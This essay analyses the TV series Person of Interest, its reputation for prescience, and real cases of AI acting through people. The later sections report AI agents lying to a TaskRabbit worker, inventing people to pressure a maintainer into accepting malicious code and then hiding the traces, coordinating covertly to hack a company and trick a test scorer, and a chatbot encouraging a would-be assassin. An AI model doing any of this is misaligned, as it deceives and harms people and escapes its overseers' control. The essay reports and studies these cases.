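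Reese and Finch finally tell Fusco about both AIs in "Sotto Voce", after he and Reese survive a siege of their police precinct. They talk beside the East River near the Queensboro Bridge, close to where Finch first offered Reese a job. Fusco rejoins the team.

The Machine shares some of the blame, since it supplied the numbers Fusco worked on and by the fifth season could have found some way to tell him the truth. But Finch chose to keep him uninformed, and the papers the Machine contributed gave Fusco a way out. The team objects to Samaritan's secrecy, yet it had kept Fusco, one of its own members, as ignorant as Devon Grice, the government agent who hunted innocent men for Samaritan.

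Fusco learns the whole truth and returns to much the same work, at greater risk. Grice might stop obeying if he learned the truth, so Samaritan has to destroy a laptop to keep him from reading it. Fusco's friends had therefore been wrong to think they had to choose for him. They had guessed correctly which side he would take, but that doesn't excuse them, since they could only find out by asking him.

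Even at the end of the series, when Fusco is recovering from a stab wound, neither he nor Shaw seems to know what has happened to Reese and Finch.

### Reese's death

In "return 0", a copy of the Machine has to follow Samaritan's last copy to a satellite, and somebody has to send it from a rooftop in Midtown. The Machine warns Finch that whoever goes will die, because Samaritan will fire a missile at the building. Finch locks Reese in a bank vault to keep him safe and goes himself, with a bullet wound in his stomach.

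On the roof, Finch finds that the antenna can't reach the satellite. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine then admits that it sent him to the wrong building because it and Reese had agreed to always put Finch first. Reese has got out of the vault and is on the correct roof, across the street.

The Machine is in poor condition by this point. According to TVmaze's *return 0 Recap*, it can't tell whether it is talking to Finch or remembering an old conversation. It was similarly confused about time when it sent Granger after Reese in "SNAFU", but now it manages to keep a promise to Reese.

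Reese goes to the roof more by choice than under orders. He knows about the missile, the Machine can't force him to go, and Finch, his employer, has locked him up to stop him. He also wants to repay Finch for giving him back his life.

But the Machine respected Reese's choice only by overriding Finch's. Finch knew about the missile too and had also decided to die. The Machine deceived him about the building and let him climb to the top of it. It could hardly have honored both men's wishes, since each was trying to die in place of the other. Even so, it had insisted on people's freedom to choose, and it tricked its own maker out of his choice to die for Reese.

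One can also doubt how free Reese was, since he was close to suicide when Finch hired him. A cynic might say that Finch just found a better use for a man who already wanted to die. Finch has similar worries. In a speech quoted in TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 10*, he asks the Machine whether the friends he has "roped into helping me" will get out alive. But by the finale, Reese has spent years saving people, has friends and has walked away from the job at least once. He is much more like Fusco, who also comes back knowing the danger, than like the drunk in the subway car.

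The Machine's ability to predict people also raises the concern that offering Reese the bargain was nearly the same as sending him to his death. In a speech from the finale, quoted in TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 13*, the Machine explains that it was built to predict people and had to understand them first, so it must have known that he would accept. But a friend who knew Reese well could also have predicted his answer, and we wouldn't say that the friend had given him an order.

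Whether Reese chooses his death or merely obeys depends on what would have happened if he had refused. He doesn't refuse this time, so we have to judge from the earlier times when he did. The Machine might well have tried to change his mind, as it did with the flight, but it had never punished him. John Greer, who dies for Samaritan one episode earlier, also chooses his death freely, so a willing death can't by itself show that the Machine treats people better than Samaritan does. Reese's earlier refusals, which have no parallel in Greer's case, are better evidence.

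Once Reese is on the roof, Samaritan's agents come up after him. The Machine tells him where to aim, as it did in "God Mode", and he does follow its directions until the upload is complete.

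## How the series came to be called prescient

In 2013, people who called *Person of Interest* prescient meant its picture of government surveillance, and in recent years they have increasingly meant its AI. They rarely have in mind scenes like the one in which Reese dies shooting where an AI tells him to.

### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, after the series' second season ended, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described PRISM, a program that collected users' data from American internet companies. In Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, an interview from that October, Nolan said he had felt "a mixture of jubilation and horror" at having been right.

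He added that the leaks weren't revelations to anyone who had read the newspapers carefully. William Binney, an earlier NSA whistleblower, had been talking about the agency's surveillance for years, and the writers had repeatedly consulted the journalist Shane Harris. Nolan also said he had based much of the Machine on Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project that Admiral John Poindexter ran after the September 11 attacks to look for terrorists in large collections of personal data.

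Even the restriction to a social security number came from Nolan asking how someone could build a real system without letting officials use it against political rivals. His answer was a black box that takes in everything and gives out only the result. He compared it to Gmail, whose users let a machine read their mail because Google promised that no human would.

GeekWire, a technology news site, called the series "surprisingly prescient" in June 2016. Its main example was "No Good Deed", an episode about an NSA whistleblower that CBS broadcast in May 2012, more than a year before Snowden's leaks. The writers had a real example to draw on, though, because Binney was already speaking in public. Plageman told GeekWire that interviewers kept asking how they had known, and said, "We thought everybody knew!"

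Nolan did claim to have been ahead in one respect. He told Smithsonian magazine that the series began by assuming the surveillance state existed, which was still a question for everyone else, and then explored what to do with it. The claim seems fair. He had no secret information, so it is a claim about judgment, and the first episode aired 21 months before the leaks.

Some commentators took the series for a defense of PRISM. Nolan called the idea ridiculous, though he conceded that the series raises the possibility that such a device could do good "in the right hands".

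### The AI warnings of 2014 and 2015

In the same interview, Nolan said that the Machine's intelligence was the part that was still fiction. A computer would have to be at least as smart as a person to work out people's motives, he said, and "we're still a long way off from that".

Seven months later, in May 2014, he told io9 that a roughly human-like intelligence would emerge in five to ten years, possibly before the series ended, and named Larry Page of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook as rivals in the race to build it. That year he also told BuzzFeed's Kate Aurthur that he was "pretty confident" of seeing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person at most kinds of thinking, within ten years. He pointed out that private companies were running the real race, rather than governments as in his story.

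Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, and the producers noticed. At Comic-Con that summer, Plageman compared the race for AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but said that this time "a bunch of billionaires in their 30s" were buying up the companies. He told his interviewer to look up DeepMind.

In *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, the interviewer, Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, praised the series for making his organization's daily work on surveillance understandable to a popular audience. He was also one of the few admirers to mention something the series got wrong. Michael Emerson, who plays Finch, told Maass that events had shown there was nothing fictional about the surveillance, and that he hoped nobody would one day say the same of a world-dominating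 AI.

AI researchers also took an interest in the series. Steve Omohundro, known for arguing that an AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, recorded a discussion with Nolan and Plageman for the third-season DVD. In *Person of Interest DVD*, Omohundro (2014) commended the series for its treatment of privacy and security, and for considering what happens when intelligent systems develop agency and conflict with one another.

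By January 2015, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning the public about AI. Nolan told io9 that his game was to ask "What if it already happened?" He described the series as real but not yet "reported in the paper", whereas in 2013 his defense had been that the surveillance was in the papers all along. Nobody could check the new claim, because an AI takeover too quiet for people to notice would look the same to them as no takeover.

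### From the finale to the first scholarship

When the series ended in 2016, critics disagreed about how well it had predicted the future. Gizmodo Australia found the last season more topical than ever, and reported that Nolan and Plageman considered Facebook the real villain. GeekWire pointed to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which came out a few weeks after the first episode, but this is a weak example because Apple must have been building Siri while Nolan was making the pilot.

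Nussbaum's essay in PopMatters is more critical. She admires the series for presenting the Machine as a person without making it human, which she thinks most films about AI fail to do. But she objects that the writers never question whether America needs the Machine. They assume that without it other large attacks would have followed September 11, and she thinks this fatally weakens anything they say about surveillance.

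Nussbaum also finds the ending too neat, because a virus kills both AIs and the world more or less returns to normal. Nolan had told Smithsonian magazine in 2013 that "you're not stuffing the genie back in the bottle". Nussbaum uses the same image to say that the finale seems intended to put the genie back, though she acknowledges that a new version of the Machine survives.

The show's reputation was still unsettled in 2019, when Television Heaven's *Person of Interest TV series* suggested that viewers return to the show in a few years to decide whether it was "laughably paranoid" or "chillingly prescient".

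The most serious criticism came in 2023, when Grondin and Hogue published *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance* in the journal *Television & New Media*. They argue that fictional technologies help shape what people accept as normal, and that the series contributes to the hype about big data as a cure-all while making surveillance seem ordinary. In their view, the series could have supported a thorough analysis of the politics of algorithmic surveillance but doesn't, because it is uncritical about AI's ability to detect threats.

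I think Grondin and Hogue are right that the series hardly ever casts doubt on the AIs' ability to see who is dangerous, though it treats the people who use them, and Samaritan's aims, with great suspicion. The series is full of abuses, such as Northern Lights' killing of Yasin Said and his friends, but Samaritan knows that those programmers are harmless and lies about them. In "4C", too, the government's operatives make the mistake, not the Machine.

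This argument also complicates the word "prescient". If a popular series helps people get used to surveillance, it partly caused its own resemblance to the world ten years later. That effect would be hard to measure, and I doubt it is large.

### The revival

The series found new admirers once AI was in the news every day. In *Este thriller de acción es la mejor serie sobre IA*, published in the Spanish newspaper El Español, Morillo (2024) wrote that the series had offered a fairly precise, prophetic vision of present technology, and named mass surveillance and the use of AI as its subjects.

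In May 2025, Nolan told the news site Semafor that people talked to him about *Person of Interest* more than about almost anything else he had done. The article, *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), opens with three plot points that now look familiar. The Machine understands speech and writing and predicts what people will do. Its followers fight over game consoles because they need the graphics chips. Samaritan has generators stolen because it needs energy.

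"I wouldn't credit us with any particular gift for prophecy," Nolan said, explaining that the information was available to anyone who looked. He had consulted Musk and two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and he credits them and his writers' room with the technical details.

Nolan's modesty makes sense because he asked people who were building or financing AI what was coming, and then they, or others like them, built it. The series' resemblance to later AI comes more from his early look at their plans than from prophecy. The AI warnings of 2014 and the series' AI plots also aren't independent of each other, since Musk had a hand in both.

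Most of the later praise is less specific. *Person of Interest*, an article in the Argentine newspaper El Litoral, claims that the series predicted "to perfection" how AI would work in security systems, which recognize faces, vehicles and license plates and act on what they find. But police forces were already using automatic plate readers when the series began. ComicBook.com's *4 Sci-Fi Shows That Predicted the Future (#3 Is Terrifyingly Accurate)* puts the series fourth, after *Max Headroom*, and credits it with foreseeing facial recognition, mass data collection and algorithms that predict shopping habits.

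In the Italian press, BadTaste's *Questa serie sci-fi su Prime Video anticipò ChatGPT di 12 anni* went further, claiming in its headline that the series anticipated ChatGPT by 12 years. The gap was 11 years, and the Machine is an unlikely forerunner of a chatbot. It spends most of the series unable to hold a conversation and hidden from nearly everyone, whereas anyone can open ChatGPT in a browser. The article more reasonably argues that the danger of AI lies in who controls it and the limits they set. That argument fits the Machine better than Samaritan, because Samaritan's director begins by asking it for orders.

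The series drew similar praise around its fifteenth anniversary. Motamayor (2026), in *15 Years Ago Today*, wrote on the film site /Film that by its end the series had "prescient thoughts on AI". Wicho (2026), in *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites* on the Spanish technology blog Microsiervos, found the show's moral and ethical questions even more relevant than when it began. He had lost track of it because its broadcast times kept changing, and watched all of it on Netflix that summer.

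Several of these pieces recommend shows to stream, and a writer recommending an old series has a strong incentive to mention the predictions that came true and omit the rest.

### What the admirers leave out

The series was most clearly wrong about the privacy movement. In 2013 Nolan expected a backlash against surveillance, though he admitted this might be wishful thinking, and the third season depicted a violent one through the group Vigilance. The actual response to Snowden was so mild that Nolan called it slightly underwhelming. Maass, who works for an organization that opposes surveillance, was glad when what he called the "silly 'privacy terrorist' story arc" ended.

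The writers were also wrong about where AI would come from. Both AIs in the series begin as government projects. By 2014 Nolan had noticed that companies were doing the real work, but he still expected it to happen out of sight. He told GeekWire that the decisive moment might come in an anonymous building in California or "in the bowels of IBM". Companies now compete to announce their AI systems, and millions of people use them.

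Every episode depends on crime prediction, but no known system can tell from phone calls and card payments that a particular person will be involved in a murder this week. Predicting shopping habits, ComicBook.com's example, is much easier. People shop constantly, so an algorithm has plenty of purchases to learn from, and a wrong guess only wastes an advertisement. Planned murders are so rare that even a very accurate system could not predict them reliably.

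Suppose ten people in a city of eight million are about to be involved in a planned killing. A system finds all ten and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 of the others. It would still flag about 800 innocent people, so only about one name in 80 would be worth following up. In the series, Finch's team usually gets one number at a time, and it nearly always leads to a real crime.

The most realistic output in the series may be the list of 30 numbers in "SNAFU", most of which are false alarms. The writers present this as a malfunction, and the false alarms stop once Finch has repaired the Machine.

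Nolan's dated forecasts should be judged more strictly than the plots, because he offered them as statements about the world. AGI did not arrive during the run of the series. His ten-year forecast ran out in 2024, and Semafor judged in May 2025 that it "now seems about right". That is generous, because people still disagree about whether any system counts as AGI, and Nolan was at the time still describing the emergence of a new sentient species as under way. Even so, he was much closer than the laymen who, as Semafor recalls, found the forecast bizarre. I think he guessed the direction well but was somewhat early on the date.

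### Foresight from known parts

The series showed some foresight, even though the facts it drew on were already public. Newspaper readers in 2011 could have known about Total Information Awareness, and by 2014 anybody could look up DeepMind, but very few people combined the two into a story about what a surveillance system would become if it could think. Someone even asked the producers whether the series needed its machine at all.

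This reply works well for surveillance. The writers assumed in 2011 what much of the public accepted only in 2013, and they kept to that assumption while interviewers treated it as science fiction. The reply also works for a few details about AI. The best example is the theft of the generators, from the spring of 2014, because electric power has become a real limit on how fast companies can expand their AI systems. The episode with the consoles is less remarkable because it dates from 2016, when researchers had been training neural networks on graphics chips for years.

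It works less well as a defense of the label itself. "Prescient" suggests that the writers knew what would happen, but a drama has to choose one version of events, with no way to express its writers' doubts. Nolan told a reporter that he was "pretty confident", but the series could only show an AI running things in New York. The writers made many such choices over 103 episodes, and some were bound to match later events. A fair count of the matches would need a list of the show's technical ideas made before anyone knew which had come true, and none of the admirers has made one.

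I'd still praise the writers, but I'd call them well informed rather than prescient. They chose their informants well and took seriously what those people told them, which is rarer in television than it should be. Nolan says much the same about himself.

### The missing human networks

Hardly any of this praise is about the people who work for the AIs. The table covers the pieces with the most on the series' predictions or ideas.

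| Source | What the series gets credit for | How people who work for an AI come in |
|---|---|---|
| Smithsonian magazine, 2013 | Mass surveillance | Finch and Reese appear as users of the Machine |
| Maass, 2014 | Mass surveillance, questions about AI | Root is an "AI-worshipping hacker" in a note on the cast |
| io9, 2015 | A takeover by AI that nobody notices | Nolan makes the AIs' human teams part of the idea |
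| GeekWire, 2016 | Mass surveillance, the growth of AI | Samaritan's team is part of the plot summary |
| PopMatters, 2016 | An AI that thinks unlike a person | Nussbaum examines why people follow each AI |
| Semafor, 2025 | AI capability, chips and energy | "Acolytes" fight for the consoles |
| BadTaste, undated | Mass surveillance, the ethics of AI | They don't |
| El Litoral, undated | AI in security systems | They don't |
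| *4 Sci-Fi Shows That Predicted the Future*, undated | Facial recognition, data collection | They don't |

Only io9 treats the human teams as part of what makes the series a realistic picture of AI, and the point comes from Nolan. Nussbaum gives the followers more thought than anyone else. She explains, for instance, that Claire Mahoney, one of Samaritan's recruits, is drawn to it because her parents died in a senseless accident and it promises her order. But Nussbaum is interpreting characters, and doesn't claim that the writers foresaw how real people would behave.

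An early exception comes from an online discussion of Nolan's AGI forecast in 2014. One viewer remarked that the series showed an AI taking over a person, an idea the viewer had very rarely seen outside circles already worried about AI.

Semafor writes in its third plot point that the AI launches the theft of the generators, but in the series Decima's employees steal them before Samaritan is fully running. The change makes the scene sound more like a prediction about AI's demand for energy, but it leaves out the people who made the decision.

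This is probably partly because cameras and chips are easy to match with news stories. A critic can compare the Machine to PRISM or a data center, but until recently there was little to compare to Thornhill's clerks. Nolan came closest to the subject in a 2024 interview for the Sundance festival, quoted by Semafor, when he said that he wasn't afraid of a robot but of "humans misusing or being misled by these technologies". He was thinking of the manipulation of public feeling through social media.

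Nolan and Plageman name Poindexter's program as a source for the Machine and DeepMind's founders as a source for AI, but they name no technical source for the human networks. Much of what Decima does with people comes from older spy stories. Greer recruits Collier much as a case officer might have in 1973, but the new idea was to put an AI in the case officer's place.

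## What AI systems have done through people since 2023

Since 2023, AI systems have hired people, lied to them, pressured them and changed their opinions. Most of the documented cases come from tests and experiments. In nearly all of them, a human had set the AI's task, whereas Samaritan chooses many of its own aims.

The table compares the main elements of the series' picture with the closest real cases.

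| In the series | Closest real case | What the people know | Who sets the AI's goal | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do paid tasks for an AI without knowing it | AI agents hire people through job websites | The task, often not who is hiring | Researchers or the agent's owner | Good |
| An AI stands behind an ordinary employer | An AI agent manages a shop | Usually that the manager is an AI | The shop's founders | Partial |
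| An AI forces people to comply | An agent presses a programmer in the name of invented people | Not that an AI invented them | Testers, who never asked for deception | Weak |
| An AI or its spokesman wins people over | AI out-argues debaters and fundraisers | That they are in a study | Researchers | Good |
| Devotees serve an AI they believe in | Users protest when a company withdraws a chatbot | That it is an AI | The company | Weak |
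| An AI runs a lasting organization of people for its own ends | None found | | | None |

### Hired for a single task

In the best-known case, OpenAI's model GPT-4 lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. OpenAI's 2023 safety report on the model included an excerpt from the test. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, which ran the test, gives the full sequence and shows that people did more of the work than the excerpt suggested.

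The researchers told the model to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with $250. The model had no browser, so a researcher clicked and typed as it instructed. It wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account.

When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and decided to give it to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced this idea with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, then asked with a laugh whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, and told him that it had a vision impairment. He solved a second puzzle and got five stars and a tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by then, so the model never logged in.

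The model generated the lie itself, although the researchers had already given it a false name to use. The worker helped unwittingly, much like the clerks who typed out the Machine's memory. But he suspected something and asked about it, which none of the clerks seems to have done.

An AI agent can now find workers without a researcher's help. RentAHuman, a website that lets agents post jobs for people, opened in February 2026 with the slogan "Robots need your body". The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a joke. One early job offered $100 for standing in a crowded place with a sign that said an AI had paid for it.

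In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 listings visible about two weeks later. About a third of them, 99, had come through channels meant for software. The channel doesn't show whether an AI acted alone, because people can also use the software channels and bots can post through the ordinary web page. The site's label for the poster didn't help workers either, since it read "human" on 300 of the 303 listings.

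The label was more varied by October but no easier to check. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a count by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, of 779 listings on the marketplace, which was built for AI employers. Of these, 676 were labeled as human, 72 (about one in eleven) as an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, agrees that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

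Even an explicit claim that an AI hired someone can mislead. In Budapest that month, someone earned $70 by standing in a square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", but an artist, Peter Weiler, had commissioned the task. Someone also completed a listing that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing never explained why. The task is as opaque as many of the errands the Machine gives Root, but we don't know whether an AI thought of it.

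When the purpose of a task is visible, it tends to be a person's. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an agent called Clawdia that ordered a timed delivery in Barcelona with no apparent human review. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper on agents that hire people, quotes what seems to be the same listing, in which an agent asks for someone to meet "My human David" at the door of a club with a cold Pepsi.

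Less innocent listings included requests for e-mail accounts in bulk and an offer of $60 an hour for impersonating somebody in job interviews. Krook points out that a worker who doesn't know he is part of a crime may lack criminal intent, and the law doesn't recognize an AI as having intent, so it may be unclear who is guilty. Samaritan's programmer Yasin Said could have raised lack of intent as a defense if Control had taken him to court. But Krook's scenarios are hypothetical, and in the fraud listings a human may well have intended the crime.

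The site also employed far fewer people than its publicity implied. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but in February workers had filled only a tiny share of the places on offer. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for one listing and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. The ordinary risk for RentAHuman workers seems to be going unpaid, which is less serious than the dangers Samaritan's workers face.

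### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, has given an agent more to do than single errands. Its founders rented a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. According to Good Morning America, they gave Luna a fairly simple prompt, and it chose the brand and ordered candles, granola and books. It then decided it needed somebody to open the shop every day.

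Luna advertised the jobs, invited 20 candidates to interview and hired two full-time staff. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that when one applicant asked why Luna's camera was off, it answered, "I'm an AI. I have no face." But The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* criticizes Luna for not telling every applicant that it was an AI, and for offering some people work after a single call of five to 15 minutes.

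Luna's staff have protections that Samaritan's operatives lack. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. When Luna recommended firing one of them, humans reviewed the recommendation before the person lost the job. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, says the company's AI-run businesses have no human "decision-makers", which is hard to reconcile with that review.

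The closest parallel in the series is Maple, the town Samaritan runs through Carrow. Both AIs give orders through a legitimate business, and in both places a worker who objects may lose their salary. But Luna's staff can find out who owns the shop and what it is for. The founders told Luna to make a profit, but it had not done so by the time of the firing. They also signed the lease, so Luna still needed people with legal standing, as Samaritan needed Senator Garrison.

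### Pressure without a threat

The clearest case of an AI pressuring a person against their will comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times. It left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure everything the models could do.

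AISI's *Incident Report* found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in ten of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, though most of the activity came from one agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to urge one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

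Humans had given the agent the goal of solving the challenge. They had not told it to deceive anyone, but they had not prohibited deception either, because AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with this kind of training. Some of the prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended limits. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI does not yet know how far the agent understood that the people were real.

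The method resembles the use of a fake audience at Peter Collier's trial. In both cases, a made-up crowd was meant to mislead the target about what other people wanted. Greer planned that deception himself before Samaritan was in power, whereas the agent in AISI's test came up with its own.

The AISI case is much weaker coercion than anything Samaritan does. Samaritan can cut off Control's warnings about terrorist attacks, and the mayor of Maple believes it can take her life. AISI's agent had no comparable leverage over the maintainer, and AISI found no real-world harm afterwards. However, AISI warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on somebody being careful.

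### Persuasion under test conditions

Samaritan rarely argues with the people it uses and leaves most of the talking to Greer and other recruiters. Evidence now suggests that an AI might be more persuasive than they are, at least in writing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

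| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters competed for cash prizes and had eight hours of paid preparation. As coaching, 43 of them practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still lost, seemingly because the AI wrote so much more. Its replies were almost instant and more than five times as long as theirs, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

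The last experiment tested whether people would act on what they had heard. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers followed up with participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also found no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment. An AI would probably have to keep talking to people to keep them as followers. The participants were also paid and had agreed to a conversation of about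 15 minutes.

The researchers chose the AI's side of each argument and told it how to argue. The participants knew they were in a study, but their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

Labeling a message as AI-generated may not protect people much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Disclosing what the AI is trying to do seems to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when it tells them it intends to persuade them. Control, likewise, did not know what Samaritan was trying to do.

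### Attachment without orders

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company temporarily brought the old model back for paying customers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes people who had used GPT-4o as a companion or in place of a therapist and who found its successors "cold" and "soulless". One Japanese user, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), compared GPT-4o to a friend and wrote, "I cried all morning."

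Some of these people were plainly attached to the model, but the protest as a whole was less cultlike than such quotations suggest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal relationship with the model in 402 (27%). Other users complained that the change had wrecked their work routines, or argued that paying customers should be able to choose their tools.

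*Empathy Is Not What Changed* leans towards treating the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about a worse product. The 27% figure suggests that it was both, sometimes in the same person. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), also suggests this. Of the roughly 57,000 posts it sorted by theme, about 11% concerned collective action and nearly 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance.

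The protesters knew that GPT-4o was an AI and which company ran it. Its goals came from OpenAI, and these studies don't show it asking anyone to campaign for it. The comparison with Root is weak mainly because she takes instructions from the Machine and risks her life to carry them out, while GPT-4o's admirers asked a company to keep a product available.

The protest still served the model's survival, whether or not the model had any interest in surviving. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem. An AI might gain defenders without trying to recruit them. The series doesn't really consider this, since both of its AIs look for the people they need.

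A British criminal case shows a more dangerous form of attachment. Krook recounts how Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man, created a companion on the chatbot app Replika and told it in December 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen. It replied with praise and reassurance. Police arrested him on royal grounds, where he was carrying a crossbow, and the judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Unlike Samaritan, whose operatives carry out its plans, the chatbot encouraged a plan that was Chail's own.

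### No lasting human organization

Samaritan's organization combines all these elements and lasts for more than a year. None of the real cases comes close to that. These are only the better-known cases, and any survey would miss an AI that stayed hidden, so we can only say that we know of no real organization like it.

Andon Market is the closest real equivalent to the show's teams of operatives, because it has a permanent staff who are given work by an AI. But its founders set the goal of making a profit, and they could close the shop. An AI agent can find many workers through RentAHuman, but most of the jobs are brief. An agent could in principle build a team by hiring the same people repeatedly, but nobody has documented one doing so for its own purposes.

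### Copies in place of recruits

AI agents that needed many helpers have tended to get them from among other agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the hack took place over several days and that the agents coordinated it on a shared message board that nobody had authorized.

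*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. OpenAI had set them a test, and they worked together on ways to trick the program that scored it. Humans had again supplied the original task, but the agents organized themselves. A human conspiracy of that size would need recruiters, wages and some way to stop its members from talking.

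Something similar happened on a small scale in AISI's test, where one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

AI agents can also spread beliefs to one another. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues put six agents to work on a software project and gave one of them a belief to spread, such as a passion for whale welfare or the supremacy of AI. Some of the others adopted it and stopped working on the project to pursue it. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones, some models resisted them completely, and a short warning protected nearly all the agents. The researchers call the risk real but limited.

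The series has one Machine and one Samaritan for most of its run, each with many human helpers. That suited television, and using people still makes sense for jobs that need a body or a signature, such as handing David his Pepsi or signing a lease. But much of the work the series gives to people is desk work, including Said's programming, and an AI can now pass much of that to another agent. In 2023, GPT-4 planned to give its CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, but a researcher sent it back to the man on TaskRabbit.

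In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, the researchers wipe each agent's working memory between sessions. The belief survives because agents write it into files that they read when they start again, whereas the Machine in "Zero Day" needs clerks to retype its memories each morning.
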